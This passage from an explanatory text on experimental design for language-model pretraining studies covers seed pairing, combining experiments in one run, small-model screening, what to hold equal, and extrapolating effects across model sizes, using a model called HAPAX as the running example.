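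One pair of runs with a shared seed is still only one observation. The HAPAX model and the normal model started from the same weights, and anything unusual about those weights could have affected the comparison. Two more pairs with other seeds showed the same general pattern, although they used different hardware and numerical precision.

Another design uses each run in several comparisons. If four features can each be present or absent, there are 16 possible corpora. With one run on each, every feature is present in eight runs and absent in eight, which is about enough to detect a 3-point average effect of each feature. This works well if the effects add up. But if two features can replace each other, each will show a moderate average effect, even though it has a large effect when the other is absent and none when the other is present. Estimating that dependence takes more runs.

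Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into a single training run. They retrained an open model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the text. One experiment, for instance, added facts about invented people and places, and another added answers to benchmark questions. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and gave similar results. On 10,000 other questions, the model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for the model without the experiments.

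This design requires each experiment's outcome to have the same distribution whether or not the others are present. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on each experiment's data separately, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant interference. The same check did detect dependence between two benchmarks, where training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge by 6.2 points. A brief test on a partly trained model could still miss interference that develops earlier or more slowly.

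Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments in one training run if they change much of the corpus or target similar behaviour. Most experiments on the origins of in-context learning target the same behaviour. If one run contained both additional paired pages and additional repetition, and few-shot accuracy rose, researchers could not tell which was responsible. Combining experiments suits narrower questions, such as how many training examples of an invented task a model needs before it recognizes that task in a prompt. Researchers could randomly assign each invented task a number of examples and treat the tasks as the experimental units. They would still need a second run to check whether the answer depends on the seed.

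Researchers can also screen ideas in small models and test only the best in large ones. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora and checked how well the small models predicted which of two corpora would give better results at 1 billion parameters. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models were correct for about 80% of pairs. Fitting curves to results from several sizes was no more efficient. An error rate of about one in five is acceptable for choosing what to test next but too high for settling a causal claim.

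Screening with small models fails when they cannot show the effect at all. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment on mathematical reasoning, models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve the problems, but the model with 179 million did not, so anyone screening at the smallest size would have dropped the idea. Screening also exaggerates the effects it selects, because the best result from many small runs probably reflects luck as well as a real effect. The final estimate should therefore come from new runs.

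### What to hold equal

Two runs cannot be equal in every respect if the treatment changes how fast the model learns, so researchers have to choose what to match. Which question they can answer depends on that choice.

| Held equal | What the comparison shows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | What the change does for a given amount of text | One model may use more computation or repeat its text more often |
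| Computation | Which use of a fixed budget works better | Anything added displaces something else |
| Final loss on the same held-out text | Whether the change improves the outcome more than other training that lowers the loss equally | The loss may itself be a result of the change |

Bi-Induct matched computation across runs, which suits a developer deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation. A scientist studying the effect of the exercises might instead keep the natural text fixed, add the exercises, and compare the result with a run that adds the same amount of other material.

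The measured effect can depend on whether models are compared at equal tokens or equal loss. One reason to match on loss is that models with the same loss often have similar abilities. Suppose that, after 80 billion tokens, the model trained on intact paired pages scores 78% and the model trained on scattered pairs scores 66%. The first model had already reached the second one's final loss after 60 billion tokens, when it scored 70%. The effect is 12 points at equal tokens but 4 at equal loss. If paired pages help partly by making the model better at predicting text in general, matching on loss removes that part of the effect. The remaining 4 points still don't isolate the pages' effect on in-context learning, because the first model had read 20 billion fewer tokens at that point.

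HAPAX shows how misleading it can be to compare models at equal loss. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was more than 1 nat above the normal model's, largely because it had learned not to repeat itself. Matching that loss would mean comparing HAPAX with a much earlier version of the normal model, which would probably have had little few-shot ability, so HAPAX would look far better than it is. But HAPAX ended with the lower loss on tokens that could not be predicted by copying, so matching on those tokens would shift the comparison the other way. For a causal claim, the main result should therefore match the models on something the researchers set, such as training tokens or computation.

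### From small models to large ones

To test whether an effect holds at larger scale, researchers need to repeat both conditions at several model sizes, with several seeds at each. They also need to choose a suitable learning rate and batch size for each model size. Magnusson and colleagues point out that poor settings can produce differences unrelated to the data. Using the same seed number at two sizes does not pair the runs. Zhao and colleagues note that the initial weights have no meaningful relation to each other.

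Showing that an effect changes with size takes more runs than showing that it exists. The change is a difference between two differences, so its variance is twice that of a single difference. If σ is 2 points, detecting a 3-point change takes 14 runs for each condition at each size, or 56 in all.

With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model scored 1.1 points below the normal model at 1 billion parameters but 2.2 points above it at 2.8 billion (25.2% against 23.0%). With one run per condition and a standard deviation between runs (σ) of 2 points, this 3.3-point change would have a standard deviation of 4 points, so it could easily be chance. But the scores are averages over 34 tasks, which may vary much less. If σ were 0.5, chance would be an unlikely explanation. More runs at both sizes are needed to tell whether the change is due to chance.

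Even if the change in sign is real, it might have happened because the larger models were at an earlier stage of training relative to their size, not because they were larger. The smaller models were trained on about 42 tokens per parameter and the larger ones on about 19. HAPAX led at both sizes when the demonstrations excluded the right answer, but that test favours it.

An effect that changes sign as models grow gives no basis for predicting results in much larger models. A straight line through the two HAPAX results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, rises by about 7 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and would predict a lead of about 21 points at a trillion parameters. The effect could just as well level off or become negative again. Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy on a counting task fell over some ranges of model size before rising again. It fell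 because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

The gap to current frontier models is also very wide. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues' comparison already included an open model with 236 billion parameters, 84 times as many as the larger HAPAX model. Developers train frontier models on far more text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. A corpus feature that only speeds up learning could make a large difference to a small model after a short run but none to a model that would have learned the same thing without it. Other effects grow with model size. For example, adding benchmark answers to the corpus in Bordt and Pawelczyk's runs raised scores more in larger models.

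Extrapolation is more reliable when an effect keeps the same sign and follows a steady trend across several model sizes, particularly if researchers use the trend to predict the result at a larger size before training that model. If the sign changes, they can look for the reason at smaller sizes, where runs take less compute. For HAPAX, a first step would be to train both sizes on the same number of tokens per parameter, with several seeds each.
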